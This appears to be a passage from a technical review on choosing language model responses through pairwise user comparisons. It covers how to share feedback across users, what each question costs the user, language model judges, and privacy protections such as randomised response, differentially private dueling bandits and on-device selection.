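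A *negative control*, a test in which a method should show no benefit, used simulated users whose preferences had nothing in common. Every rival method that shared information between users had 48% to 207% more avoidable regret than learning each user's preferences separately. CODuel stayed within 1% of that baseline because it checks whether sharing works. Before each choice, it makes one prediction based on earlier users and another based only on the current user's choices. It uses data from earlier users to choose which pairs to show only if the predictions based on earlier users have been better over the completed sessions. Without this check, its avoidable regret was 13% higher than with no sharing.

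In a second control, the researchers kept the simulated students but shuffled the persona labels separately for each one, so one student's liking for proofs might correspond to another's liking for analogies. In this control, CODuel did about as well as learning alone, even without the check.

The check protects users as a group, so if sharing helps most of them, it stays on for everyone, including a newcomer whose tastes are the opposite of the majority's. CODuel's scores for the eight profiles ranged from 29, for a student retaking the course, to 61, for a humanities graduate. CODuel beat CoLSTIM on all eight, but Puech and colleagues caution that an average gain does not mean every kind of student benefits.

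The program can adapt to an unusual user within a question or two if it has already identified a group of similar users. Suppose that 90% of earlier users prefer the roast and 10% prefer the curry, and that each type picks its favourite 88% of the time. A newcomer who picks the curry once has a 45% chance of belonging to the minority, and after picking it twice the chance is 86%. Somebody who fits neither type has to rely on the broad group, whose guaranteed weight shrinks as more people use the program.

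A program could also run CODuel's check within each session, and ignore earlier users once a scoring model based only on the current user's choices makes better predictions. With only ten comparisons, this switch would often come too late to help. Asking the user directly, as MACO does, could be quicker, since someone who dislikes what most people like can usually say so. The program could also share feedback between users only on matters where people rarely differ, such as whether a recipe is complete, and learn about spiciness from the current user alone. This would reduce privacy risks, because the program would need to store less about other people's tastes.

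## What it costs to ask

Feedback from earlier sessions can reduce the number of questions, but each remaining question takes some of the user's time. The user has to wait for the model, read the responses and stay patient, and somebody pays for the tokens in the response pool. For most text, the user's reading time is worth more than the tokens.

### Reading costs more than generating

A pool of 50 responses of 300 words each contains 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the pool would cost about $0.80. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $10 per million, so the pool would cost $0.20 with that model. Models that reason before they answer cost more, because providers also charge for the reasoning. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each response, the pool would cost $4.80.

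At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult, one response takes 75 seconds to read. If the current favourite stays on screen, the user reads two responses for the first comparison and one for each of the other nine, which makes 11 responses and takes about 14 minutes. If both responses are new each time, the user reads 20, which takes 25 minutes. APOHF and UserAlign fall between these figures because they always show the current favourite, but it is sometimes a response the user has not yet read.

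If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the reading costs between $4.60 and $8.30, or six to ten times as much as the $0.80 pool. A comparison with one new response costs $0.42, so doubling the pool to 100 responses would cost about as much as two more comparisons.

Users wait less if the program generates the pool in advance. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, timed CUPID, a program that helps a user choose a language model by showing responses from two models at a time. Each round took between 6 and 19 seconds. CUPID's own calculations took less than a second of that, even with 125 models to choose from, and the models spent most of the rest generating responses. CUPID needs new responses in every round, but a program with a response pool can generate all 50 in parallel and let the user start comparing the first pair while the model finishes the others.

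Of everything that questions use up, the user's patience is the hardest to measure. A tired user may give up, or start skimming and answer carelessly. If their reliability drops from 80% to 60%, each answer provides only a tenth as much information. The program should always have a response ready to return, so that a user who stops early still benefits from the questions they answered.

### When another question is worth asking

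A program should ask again only if it expects the answer to improve the final response by more than the comparison costs. Suppose it would currently return the response with the highest expected utility, $M$. Let $M_x$ and $M_y$ be the highest expected utilities after the person picks $x$ or $y$. The expected gain from the question is

$$G = P(x \succ y)\,M_x + P(y \succ x)\,M_y - M$$

If the program would return the same response after either answer, $G$ is zero. To compare the gain with the cost, let $v$ be the number of minutes of the user's time that one unit of utility is worth each time they use the response, $k$ the number of uses, and $c$ the number of minutes the comparison takes. The rule is to ask if

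$$k\,v\,G > c$$

In the dinner example, suppose the program thinks there is a 60% chance that the person likes the curry better than the stew by one unit of utility, and a 40% chance of the reverse. An error-free answer would add 0.4 units on average, because 40% of the time it would replace the curry with a dish worth one unit more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the better dish only 73% of the time, so the gain falls to 0.13 units.

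If the program already gives the curry an 80% chance of being the better choice, asking once more has no expected gain, because a single vote for the stew would not change the recommendation. Two votes for the stew would change it, so asking twice has an expected gain of 0.05. A rule based only on the gain from the next question can therefore stop too early.

The same reasoning can help to choose the pair. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs using the expected utility of the best option, $E[\max\{u(x),u(y)\}]$. If answers were error-free and the program returned the winner, subtracting $M$ from this number would give the expected gain. UserAlign's stopping rule instead compares the largest possible gain with a fixed threshold, so UserAlign can keep asking about improvements that are possible but unlikely.

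The number of questions that pass the test depends mostly on what the user will do with the response. Suppose the user never makes a mistake and always compares the best response so far with a random new one. If utilities are normally distributed, the first comparison raises the expected utility of the best response by 0.56 standard deviations, the second by 0.28, the fifth by 0.10 and the tenth by 0.05. In the table, responses are 300 words long, so each comparison takes 1.25 minutes. The values in the second column are illustrative.

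| Request | Worth of an improvement of one standard deviation | Comparisons worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Quick factual question | 1 minute | 0 |
| Tonight's dinner | 10 minutes | 4 |
| Wedding speech | 1 hour | 20 |
| Writing style used 100 times | 1 minute per use | about 30 |

Comparing answers to a factual question isn't worth the user's time, even if the answers are short, because the user usually can't tell which one is right. Comparing logos is clearly worthwhile, since a company may use its logo for years and comparing two takes a few seconds. With a speech or a writing style, the user will probably run out of patience while more comparisons would still be worthwhile.

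After ten comparisons, the user has read 11 responses. A good selection algorithm finds better candidates than random selection does, but the improvement is limited because the best of 11 random responses is already 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of all 50 is 2.2 above it.

The program can only estimate how much users value their time or a better speech. A button labelled "use this one" would let users apply the rule themselves.

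### Getting more from each minute

One way to collect more feedback is to show several items at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with short videos of a simulated robot learning to hop. The interface arranges the videos in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. The user selects two groups and marks which is better. The program turns this one decision into several preferences by pairing videos across the groups, with each video in at least one pair.

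Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning used both this interface and ordinary pairs for 21 minutes each. With groups, they gave 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of the preferences were wrong by the task's true score, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The robots trained on group preferences scored 61% higher on average, but with ten participants the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more mentally demanding, though one called the pairwise version "slightly boring and repetitive".

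The 86.7% overstates the gain in information, because preferences derived from one decision are not independent. In a simulation that gave every method the same number of preferences, groups suggested by the algorithm led to worse robots than single pairs did. Groups the simulated user picked by exploring the chart did much better than the algorithm's, so part of the benefit may come from letting people explore and choose what to compare.

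For long text, showing several responses at once saves clicks but hardly any reading. A user who picks the best of four 300-word responses reads for about five minutes. Comparing them two at a time, with the favourite left on screen, takes three choices and the same reading time, but the program can choose each new response based on the user's previous choice. Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their design would scale to the outputs of language models. It seems better suited to logos and headlines, which people can take in at a glance. For longer texts, a user could read eight 40-word summaries in about the time it takes to read one response, but a summary wouldn't show, for example, whether the jokes in a speech work.

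Users can also give feedback by writing comments. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, a person trying to improve a system, such as a car design, looks at results such as weight and crash safety and answers questions about them in their own words. A language model uses all the comments so far to predict which of two results the person would prefer, for up to 64 pairs per round, and these predictions train the scoring model. On average over ten test problems, one comment per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons. The advantage was largest in the first rounds, and the methods that used comparisons or scores later caught up.

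All the comments came from a language model that had a written description of the true utility function. Few people can describe their own tastes that precisely, so a real comment would probably replace fewer comparisons. It can still be worth the time. Typing "no coconut, and ready in half an hour" takes about 15 seconds, a fifth of the time needed to read another response, and gives the program information that an embedding might miss. The program can also add the comment to the prompt and generate new responses, which helps if every response in the pool contains coconut.

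CUPID also accepts comments. In one test with simulated users, comments reduced the average number of rounds needed to find a suitable model from 4.2 to 2.2. The reduction was smaller in two other tests, and comments made no difference in a fourth.

A program can also learn more from the choices a user has already made. *Preference is More than Comparisons*, by Wang, Sun and Li, presents a method that counts each choice at full weight for the pair the user saw and at a reduced weight for similar pairs. If the user picks a Thai curry over a beef roast, the choice also counts as weak evidence that they would pick an Indian curry over a lamb roast. A scoring model transfers evidence in a similar way, but this method does not assume that every response has a utility, so it can represent circular preferences.

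Borrowed evidence helps only if the pairs are similar enough. Suppose the user has compared a pair directly $n$ times, and the program adds one choice from a related pair with weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about the first pair shrinks only if

$$w > \sqrt{n(n+1)} - n$$

The threshold is 0.41 after one direct comparison and approaches 0.5 as $n$ grows. Below it, the borrowed choice makes the estimate less certain. Wang and colleagues set the weights using text similarity and a language model's judgments, so the user does no extra work. In a simulated test on language model responses, adding borrowed evidence reduced the regret of two standard algorithms. But the test ran for 2,000 comparisons, so it does not show how much the method would help someone who answers ten questions.

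### Putting the cost into the algorithm

Some algorithms take costs into account when they choose a pair. CUPID gives each model a score made up of its predicted utility, a bonus for uncertainty and a bonus if the model fits the user's comments. It then subtracts the model's price multiplied by a penalty rate $r$, and shows responses from the models with the highest scores. (An optional further penalty stops it from picking the same model too often.) The penalty rate changes after every round:

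$$r_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; r_t + \eta\,(c_t - c_{\text{target}})\}$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of the last round, $c_{\text{target}}$ is roughly the total budget divided by the permitted number of rounds, and $\eta$ controls how fast the rate reacts. Expensive models lose more of their score when spending exceeds the target, and the penalty shrinks towards zero when spending is below it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CUPID on 25 OpenAI models with 20 simulated users. CUPID found a suitable model every time, at an average cost of 4 to 7 cents. Without the penalty, the cost was higher in three of the four tests, but never by more than 3 cents. In a study with 51 people, CUPID's choices were cheaper than those of a method that ignored cost, and participants rated them about as highly or higher. That saving would matter to a company that planned to use the chosen model for months, but during the search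 a few cents matter much less than the user's time.

With a response pool, the program has already generated the responses, so the budget should be in minutes of the user's time. Suppose the user allows 15 minutes for ten comparisons, a target of 1.5 minutes each. Comparing the first two responses, both new and 300 words long, takes 2.5 minutes. With $\eta = 0.2$, the penalty rate rises from 0 to 0.2. An unread 600-word response then loses 0.5 from its score, an unread 150-word response loses 0.13, and a response the user has already read loses almost nothing. The penalty should affect only which responses the program shows. If it also affected which one the program returns, the user would get a short speech because short speeches are quicker to compare.

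Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, study the lowest possible cost of finding the best option. They assume that some option $m^\star$ beats every other more than half the time, and that a comparison costs the sum of the known costs of its two options. If $p_{mn}$ is the chance that $m$ beats $n$, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong result, they prove that the expected total cost is at least

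$$\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}\;\sum_{m\neq m^\star}\;\min_{n:\,p_{mn}<1/2}\frac{c_m+c_n}{d(p_{mn})}$$

where $d(p) = p\ln 2p + (1-p)\ln 2(1-p)$ measures how much evidence one comparison gives that $m$ loses to $n$. To rule out an option, the program only has to show that it loses to something, so it should choose the opponent that gives the most evidence for the money.

That opponent doesn't have to be the best option. Suppose the curry recipe takes three minutes to read and the others take one each. Comparing the roast with the curry gives 50% more evidence against the roast than comparing it with the stew, but it takes four minutes instead of two. So ruling out the roast takes about a quarter less time if it is compared with the stew.

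Gharat and colleagues' algorithm uses the choices so far to estimate the cheapest mix of pairs to ask about, then asks about the pair furthest behind its share. On preference data from Chatbot Arena, it cost less than a version that ignored costs. But its guarantee applies only to extremely small chances of error, and it has to try every pair, which is impractical with a pool of 50. The bound also implies that close options take many comparisons to separate. With a 5% chance of error, ruling out the stew, which loses only to the curry, would take at least 53 comparisons of those two dishes.

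Comparing models takes the user about the same time at every comparison, because the models write new text each time. An individual response takes much less time to judge again once the user has read it. This is a reason to compare new responses with familiar ones, even if a pair of unread responses would be slightly more informative.

### A language model as the judge

The main alternative to asking the user is to have a language model choose between the responses. Comparing two 300-word responses takes about 900 input tokens, including instructions. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, that costs about $0.002, or $0.004 to compare the pair in both orders. The user's reading time for the same comparison costs about 100 times as much.

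Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, use the same language model to write answers and to judge them. Each round works as follows:

1. The program fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the judgments so far, which gives each answer an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty.
2. It picks pairs by a form of double Thompson sampling. The judge sees each pair twice with the order swapped, and the program ignores the result if the two verdicts differ.
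3. It shows the model several of the best answers along with their estimated utilities, and the model writes new ones.

On 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, a small model with 4 billion weights started at 57% accuracy, reached 90% after ten rounds and finished at 94%. The strongest alternative was at least 20 percentage points behind. On 99 programming problems, a larger model reached 37.4%, more than 12 points higher than with other methods that repeatedly revise their answers. The search ran for up to 200 rounds of 40 new programs each, too many for a human judge to keep up with.

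Much of the gain on mathematics came from writing new answers. Accuracy was much lower when the same judge chose among independently written answers, as in best-of-N. These results are therefore better evidence about revising responses than about choosing from a fixed pool. Both tests also used questions with right answers, unlike a request for a dinner suggestion.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a judge to choose among prompts. It runs two prompts on the same examples, and the judge picks the better output. The method uses double Thompson sampling to search for the prompt that beats the most others, and it periodically writes variations of the current leader. Among methods that did not use the correct answers, it had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On a question-answering dataset, ten rounds of 50 judgments took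 three to four and a half minutes. A person would need more than ten hours to make those 500 judgments if each one required reading a new 300-word response.

The judge's reliability varied between tasks. When two prompts gave different answers, Llama 3.3, acting as the judge, picked the correct one 89% of the time on an object-tracking task but only 59% on one about geometric shapes. Replacing it with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised these figures to 98% and 87%. A stronger model is therefore a good remedy when the judge can't recognise a right answer.

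It does not help when the judge lacks information about the user. No model can tell from the prompt "What should I cook for dinner tonight?" that the user can't stand coconut, had curry yesterday or has a guest who doesn't eat meat. The study of people's own ChatGPT queries showed that notes about the user help less than one might expect.

A judge's agreement with people in general is weak evidence that it can predict what any one person prefers. Wu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to compare 20 pairs of outputs, and on average 87% of them agreed with the judge. But the volunteers used the judge's criteria of accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, and the judge had scored the two outputs in every pair differently. Wu and colleagues did not ask the volunteers which output they would want for themselves.

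More judgments would not solve this problem, because they average out random errors but not consistent biases, such as a judge's preference for confident writing. Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method amplifies such biases, and that this may be worst in subjective tasks such as creative writing.

### Pruning the pool before asking

A judge can still save the user time by removing poor responses before the first question. DUEL-EVOLVE stops considering an answer when the top of its plausible utility range is below the bottom of the best answer's range. This rule would be risky if applied directly to a response pool, because the ranges describe the judge's taste, and enough judgments would narrow them until only the judge's favourites remained.

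How far to prune depends on how closely the judge's scores match the user's preferences. The table gives the approximate chance that pruning keeps the user's favourite of 50 responses, assuming that the judge's scores and the user's utilities are both normally distributed.

| How often judge and user agree on a random pair | Judge keeps 25 responses | Judge keeps 10 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 90% | 63% |
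| 60% | 76% | 44% |

Removing the worst half of the responses is worthwhile if the ranking used to choose them agrees with the user two-thirds of the time. The user can then read 11 responses from the remaining half instead of 19 from the full pool, which saves ten minutes, and the best one will be about as good on average. Keeping only ten responses would discard the user's favourite more than a third of the time.

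The risk is smaller if the judge checks narrower requirements, such as whether a speech includes the names the user supplied. The program can then choose varied responses from those that pass, including some the judge would not have picked, and leave questions of taste to the user.

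## What comparisons reveal about the user and how to protect it

Users who compare responses give up some privacy as well as time. When the program runs on the provider's servers, the provider sees the prompt, the pairs of responses and the user's choices, which together give a partial ranking of the pool. If the provider keeps the choices from many sessions and fits a scoring model to them, that model is a profile of the user's tastes.

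A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so ten comparisons reveal no more than the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. In a single session, the prompt usually reveals more. But over time, a user's choices can together reveal things the user never typed. Suppose that 10% of users have high blood pressure and pick the less salty of two recipes 80% of the time, while everyone else picks it half the time. If a user picks the less salty recipe in 8 of 10 such comparisons, the probability that they have high blood pressure rises from 10% to 43%, and if they pick it in 16 of 20, the probability rises to 84%.

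### What chat logs give away

Most available measurements of such inference come from chat logs, which contain much more text than a record of choices. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then used an open language model to infer three traits from the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications (1 is perfect).

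| Trait | Language model | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

For at least half of the users whose country or gender the model identified reliably, it needed only the first 5% of their history, or around 50 messages for an average history. The result for country is less alarming because language can reveal it, and someone in this group who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian. The model also guessed how 212 of the Indian users had voted, with an F1 score of 0.52.

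The model also made important errors. It identified only half of the women as women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group, and its explanations often treated technical skill as a sign of a young Western man. A preference profile could mislead in the same way. Someone who picks low-salt recipes because they cook for a parent would get the same 84% in the example above.

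Personality is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained classifiers on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three levels of each trait. The classifiers beat random guessing in several cases. They highlight extraversion, for which accuracy was 44% above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a top accuracy of about 60%. But Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three language models on 555 interviews and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality scores is still limited.

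A program can infer users' traits better when it chooses what to ask. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot instructed to draw out relevant information estimated personality traits with an average correlation of 0.44 with people's actual scores, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. A program that picks informative pairs of responses also chooses what to ask, although it does so to find a good response. The same selection rules could find the pairs that best separate people with high blood pressure from everyone else.

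With APOHF and UserAlign, anyone who sees only the sequence of pairs can work out many of the user's choices, because both methods usually keep the current favourite on screen. Ads can reveal information about a person in a similar way, since the ads they see depend on what advertisers have already inferred about them. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a language model correctly guessed people's preferred political party from the ads in one browsing session 35% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

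A stored profile can also become sensitive without the user intending it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users for later conversations, and classifies 2,899 of them (41%) as health information. These notes are in plain English, so users can read them and delete the ones they dislike, whereas a list of 64 weights is much harder to check.

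### What providers do with rated conversations

The three largest chatbot providers treat feedback differently from ordinary conversation, so a user who has opted out of training can bring a conversation back into the training data by rating a response in it. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that OpenAI may train on the entire conversation in that case, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives a similar rule for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying answers, updated in October 2026, feedback also covers other recent chats.

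| Provider | What it may keep when a user gives feedback | For how long | Human review | Use for training after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The entire conversation | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic | The entire conversation | Up to 5 years | Not stated | Yes |
| Google | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps | Up to 3 years | Yes | Yes |

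Giving feedback can override a user's privacy settings. With its "Keep activity" setting off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not use them to improve its models, unless the user gives feedback. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* gives a retention period of 30 days for people who decline training, but five years for feedback. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that the opt-out doesn't stop Anthropic from processing content that users report through feedback.

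Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it uses feedback, and does not combine feedback with the user's other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. But Zaman and Garimella's results show that a conversation can reveal a lot about its author even without a name attached.

These rules mostly concern rating buttons. If a provider showed two responses and asked which was better, the answer would probably count as feedback too. But when an independent app runs its own comparisons, the model provider sees the prompt and the candidate responses, while only the app's developer sees the user's choices. OpenAI does not train on data from such business customers by default. The user has to trust both the developer and the provider, and the developer may have weaker rules about choices than the provider has about prompts.

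### Randomised response

A user can contribute choices without fully trusting whoever collects them. In *randomised response*, the user's device sometimes reports the opposite of the real choice. It tells the truth with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}$$

and flips the choice otherwise. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. At $\varepsilon = 1$, 73% of reports are true. At $\varepsilon = 3$, 95% are.

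This satisfies *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much a released result can reveal. Any report from the device is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under one choice as under the other. At $\varepsilon = 1$, someone who thought the two choices equally likely before seeing the report can therefore become at most 73% sure of the real one, so the user can deny even a true report.

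The price is more comparisons. If the user prefers the first response with probability $p$, the device reports it with probability

$$q = \frac12 + (2\alpha-1)\left(p-\frac12\right)$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.46, so a preference of 60% looks like one of 54.6%. The margin over 50% shrinks to 0.46 times its size, but the random scatter of near-even choices hardly changes, so detecting the preference takes $1/0.46^2$, or about 4.7, times as many comparisons. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor for training a model on private choices.

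The flips do more harm when preferences are clear, because they add scatter that wasn't there before. The fourth column of the table shows how much for a pair like the curry and the roast.

| $\varepsilon$ | Share of true reports | Comparisons needed when choices are near even | Comparisons needed when $p$ is 88% | Chance that ten reports are all true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 400 times as many | 950 times as many | 0.2% |
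| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times | 9.8 times | 4% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 62% |

Ten comparisons at $\varepsilon = 1$ thus give about as much information as two ordinary ones, which is too few to find a good dinner. At $\varepsilon = 3$, they give about as much as eight.

The scoring model has to account for the flips, or it will underestimate the strength of the user's preferences. Because $\alpha$ is known, the program can use the formula for $q$ in place of the plain Bradley-Terry probability when it fits the choices. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses a formula of the same form for inattentive users, with an unknown "attentiveness" in place of $2\alpha-1$. To a provider, a careful user with $\varepsilon = 1$ looks like someone who decides 54% of their answers by coin toss. A provider that screens out careless users could easily discard users who flip answers for privacy too.

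Methods that assume error-free feedback, such as UserAlign, fail because a single false report rules out the true preference vector. Even if the user never makes a mistake, at $\varepsilon = 3$ this would happen in more than a third of ten-question sessions in which every answer matters (last column). A program that lowers the weight of contradicted vectors instead of ruling them out can cope with flips if the flip rate is known.

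Randomised response also hides only the user's choice. The provider still sees the prompt, and a prompt such as "low-salt dinners for someone recovering from a heart attack" reveals more about the user than any choice between the recipes.

### How the privacy loss adds up

The privacy guarantee weakens with each comparison in a session. If a device reports $k$ choices at $\varepsilon$ each, a set of reports can be at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one set of choices as under another. For ten comparisons at $\varepsilon = 1$, this limit is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

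That is the worst case, but the typical case also reveals a lot. Suppose that people on a low-salt diet always pick the less salty recipe and everyone else always picks the saltier one. Each report of a less salty choice multiplies the odds that the user is on the diet by $e$, or about 2.7, and each report of a saltier choice divides them by the same factor. In ten comparisons, a dieter's device reports the less salty recipe 7.3 times on average and the saltier one 2.7 times. The difference of 4.6 reports multiplies the odds by $e^{4.6}$, or about 100, so an observer who started with even odds would typically end up 99% sure that the user is on the diet.

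Keeping the total $\varepsilon$ at 1 over ten comparisons requires $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each, which makes the reports almost pure noise. One person's repeated choices therefore can't be both well protected and useful to the provider. The scoring model makes this conflict unavoidable because it combines evidence about one underlying taste, just as a snooper would.

Asking the same question twice also weakens the protection if the device decides independently each time whether to flip the answer. The device can prevent this by storing its first report for each pair and repeating it. Repeated questions then reveal nothing new, so the program can no longer use them to correct the user's mistakes.

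### Private training on many people's choices

The trade-off between privacy and accuracy is much better when many people contribute one choice each, because nobody's privacy loss accumulates and the large number of reports makes up for the noise. Wu and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 1 billion weights on 38,821 comparisons, after flipping some of the labels at random. The table shows how many noise-free comparisons would carry about as much information as the noisy ones.

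| Training | Equivalent noise-free comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None on comparisons | – | 53.8% |
| Private, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | about 100 | 53.0% |
| Private, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | about 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Private, $\varepsilon = 2$ | about 22,500 | 60.7% |
| Another method, no privacy | 38,821 | 70.4% |

The two smallest values of $\varepsilon$ gave no clear improvement, since with only 2,313 comparisons in the test, differences of a point or two could be due to chance. At $\varepsilon = 2$ the gain was real, but less than half the gain without privacy. Some of the gap may come from the training method, because Wu and colleagues did not run their own method on unflipped choices.

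They also analyse a version that selects pairs as the choices come in, and their bound on its regret grows by the same factor of 4.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$. That algorithm takes too much computation to run in practice, so they did not test it.

### Private dueling bandits

With a trusted server, the noise can be smaller, because the server receives the real choices and adds noise only to the totals that determine which pair it shows next. Changing any one choice then changes the probability of any later sequence of pairs by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. *DP-Dueling* (Saha and Asi, 2024) introduced the first dueling bandit algorithms with this kind of guarantee.

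Their algorithm for a finite pool works by elimination:

1. The program takes the responses in turn and compares each with a random opponent from those that remain.
2. It keeps a noisy count of each response's wins.
3. It computes a range for each response's win rate, wide enough to allow for both chance and the added noise.
4. It drops a response when the top of its range is below the bottom of another's.

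The program uses a *binary tree mechanism*, which adds noise to sums over blocks of choices, because adding separate noise to every choice would make the error in the counts grow quickly. For example, it gets the total after seven choices by adding the noisy sums for the first four, the next two and the last one. This total contains three pieces of noise instead of seven, and the number of pieces grows only logarithmically with the number of choices.

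For $K$ responses and $T$ rounds, Saha and Asi prove that the total regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac{\ln(KT)}{\Delta_i} + \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

apart from further logarithms. Here $\Delta_i$ is how far the best response's chance of beating response $i$ exceeds 50%. The sum is the usual regret without privacy, and $K/\varepsilon$ is the price of privacy. They also prove that no private algorithm can avoid a price of this order. With 50 responses, it is about 50 units at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 500 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and it barely grows with the number of rounds. A search engine with millions of users would hardly notice it.

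Protecting privacy this way weakens the performance guarantee too much for it to be useful in a short session. With 50 responses, 1,000 rounds and $\varepsilon = 1$, the proof allows the program to show a response that loses to the best one 75% of the time more than 500,000 times before eliminating it.

Saha and Asi's second algorithm, for responses with $d$ features, has regret of order $d^6/\varepsilon + d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms and the slope of the preference curve. They describe privacy as free when $T$ is much larger than $d$, because the second term is the regret without privacy. But at $\varepsilon = 1$ the second term is larger than the first only when $T$ exceeds $d^{10}$, which takes about 1,000 comparisons with two features and about $10^{18}$ with 64.

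The guarantee also protects against an observer who sees the pairs but not the choices. When a program serves one user, normally only that user sees the pairs. The provider, which most people would worry about more, has the real choices. Private dueling bandits are therefore useful mainly when one scoring model serves many people, because they stop later users from working out what an earlier user chose. Even then, the definition covers one choice at a time, so someone who answered ten questions has a total $\varepsilon$ ten times as large.

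### Sharing updates instead of choices

In *federated learning*, each device keeps its own data and sends a server only the updates to a shared model that it computes from them. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply this to comparisons in *Federated Linear Dueling Bandits*, and name choosing among language model responses as one use. Each device picks a pair to compare using the shared preference vector and an uncertainty bonus. After the user chooses, the device computes a gradient, which shows how to change the vector to fit the choice better. The server sums the devices' gradients, adjusts the vector and sends it back.

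Pooling lowers regret. With $N$ users, the bound on average regret per user is of order $d + d\sqrt T/N$, again ignoring logarithms and the slope of the curve. Achieving this bound may require the devices to exchange gradients with the server many times per comparison. A more practical version needs only one exchange, but its general bound doesn't improve as more users join. Both versions beat separate learning in simulations with 50 to 150 users, ten options and five features. The simulations and proofs assume that everyone has the same preference vector, so the results don't cover people with different tastes.

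The privacy benefit is smaller than it sounds, because a gradient can reveal the choice behind it. For a single comparison, the gradient is

$$-(1-p)\,\big(\phi(\text{winner})-\phi(\text{loser})\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the current model gave to the user's choice and $\phi$ is the embedding. Suppose that the person in the dinner example compares the curry with the stew when the model has no opinion yet. The gradient is $(-0.25,\,0)$ if they pick the curry and $(0.25,\,0)$ if they pick the stew, so its sign tells the server which dish won. In the practical version, the device sends a gradient like this after every comparison. A server that wrote the responses knows their embeddings and could usually identify the pair as well.

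Huang and colleagues add no noise to the gradients, so their method has no differential privacy guarantee. Devices could add noise, or encrypt the gradients so that the server can read only their sum. *Differentially-Private Federated Linear Bandits* (2020) combines federated learning with differential privacy, but its method learns from numerical rewards instead of comparisons. One of its experiments ran for 10 million rounds, a scale that again suits a large service better than a person choosing a dinner.

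### Choosing on the user's own device

The simplest protection for a single user is to keep their choices on their own device. The server generates the whole pool, computes the embeddings and sends both to the device. The device then selects the pairs, records the choices, fits the scoring model and picks the final response.

This requires very little of the device. Fifty responses of 300 words take up about 90 kilobytes, and 64 numbers for each add about 13 more. Even APOHF's neural network has only about 25,700 weights. No false reports are needed, so the search works as well as it would on a server, and asking more questions doesn't weaken the protection. The choices also don't count as feedback under the providers' policies unless the user presses a rating button.

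To keep the user's choices private, the device must download the whole pool at the start. If it fetched each response only when needed, the order of its requests would reveal much about the choices, as the sequence of pairs does. The app must also not send usage statistics, such as how long each response stayed on screen.

If the choices are kept private, they can't help anyone else. The device can still benefit from earlier users by downloading a statistical description of their preferences and updating it locally with its owner's choices. The data for that description has to come from someone. Volunteers could supply it using randomised response, preferably with one or two choices each to keep their privacy loss small.

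### What leaks when the conversation continues

Local selection works best when the user takes the response elsewhere, as with a speech or a letter. If they want to continue the conversation, the model needs the chosen response as context, which reveals the choice to the server.

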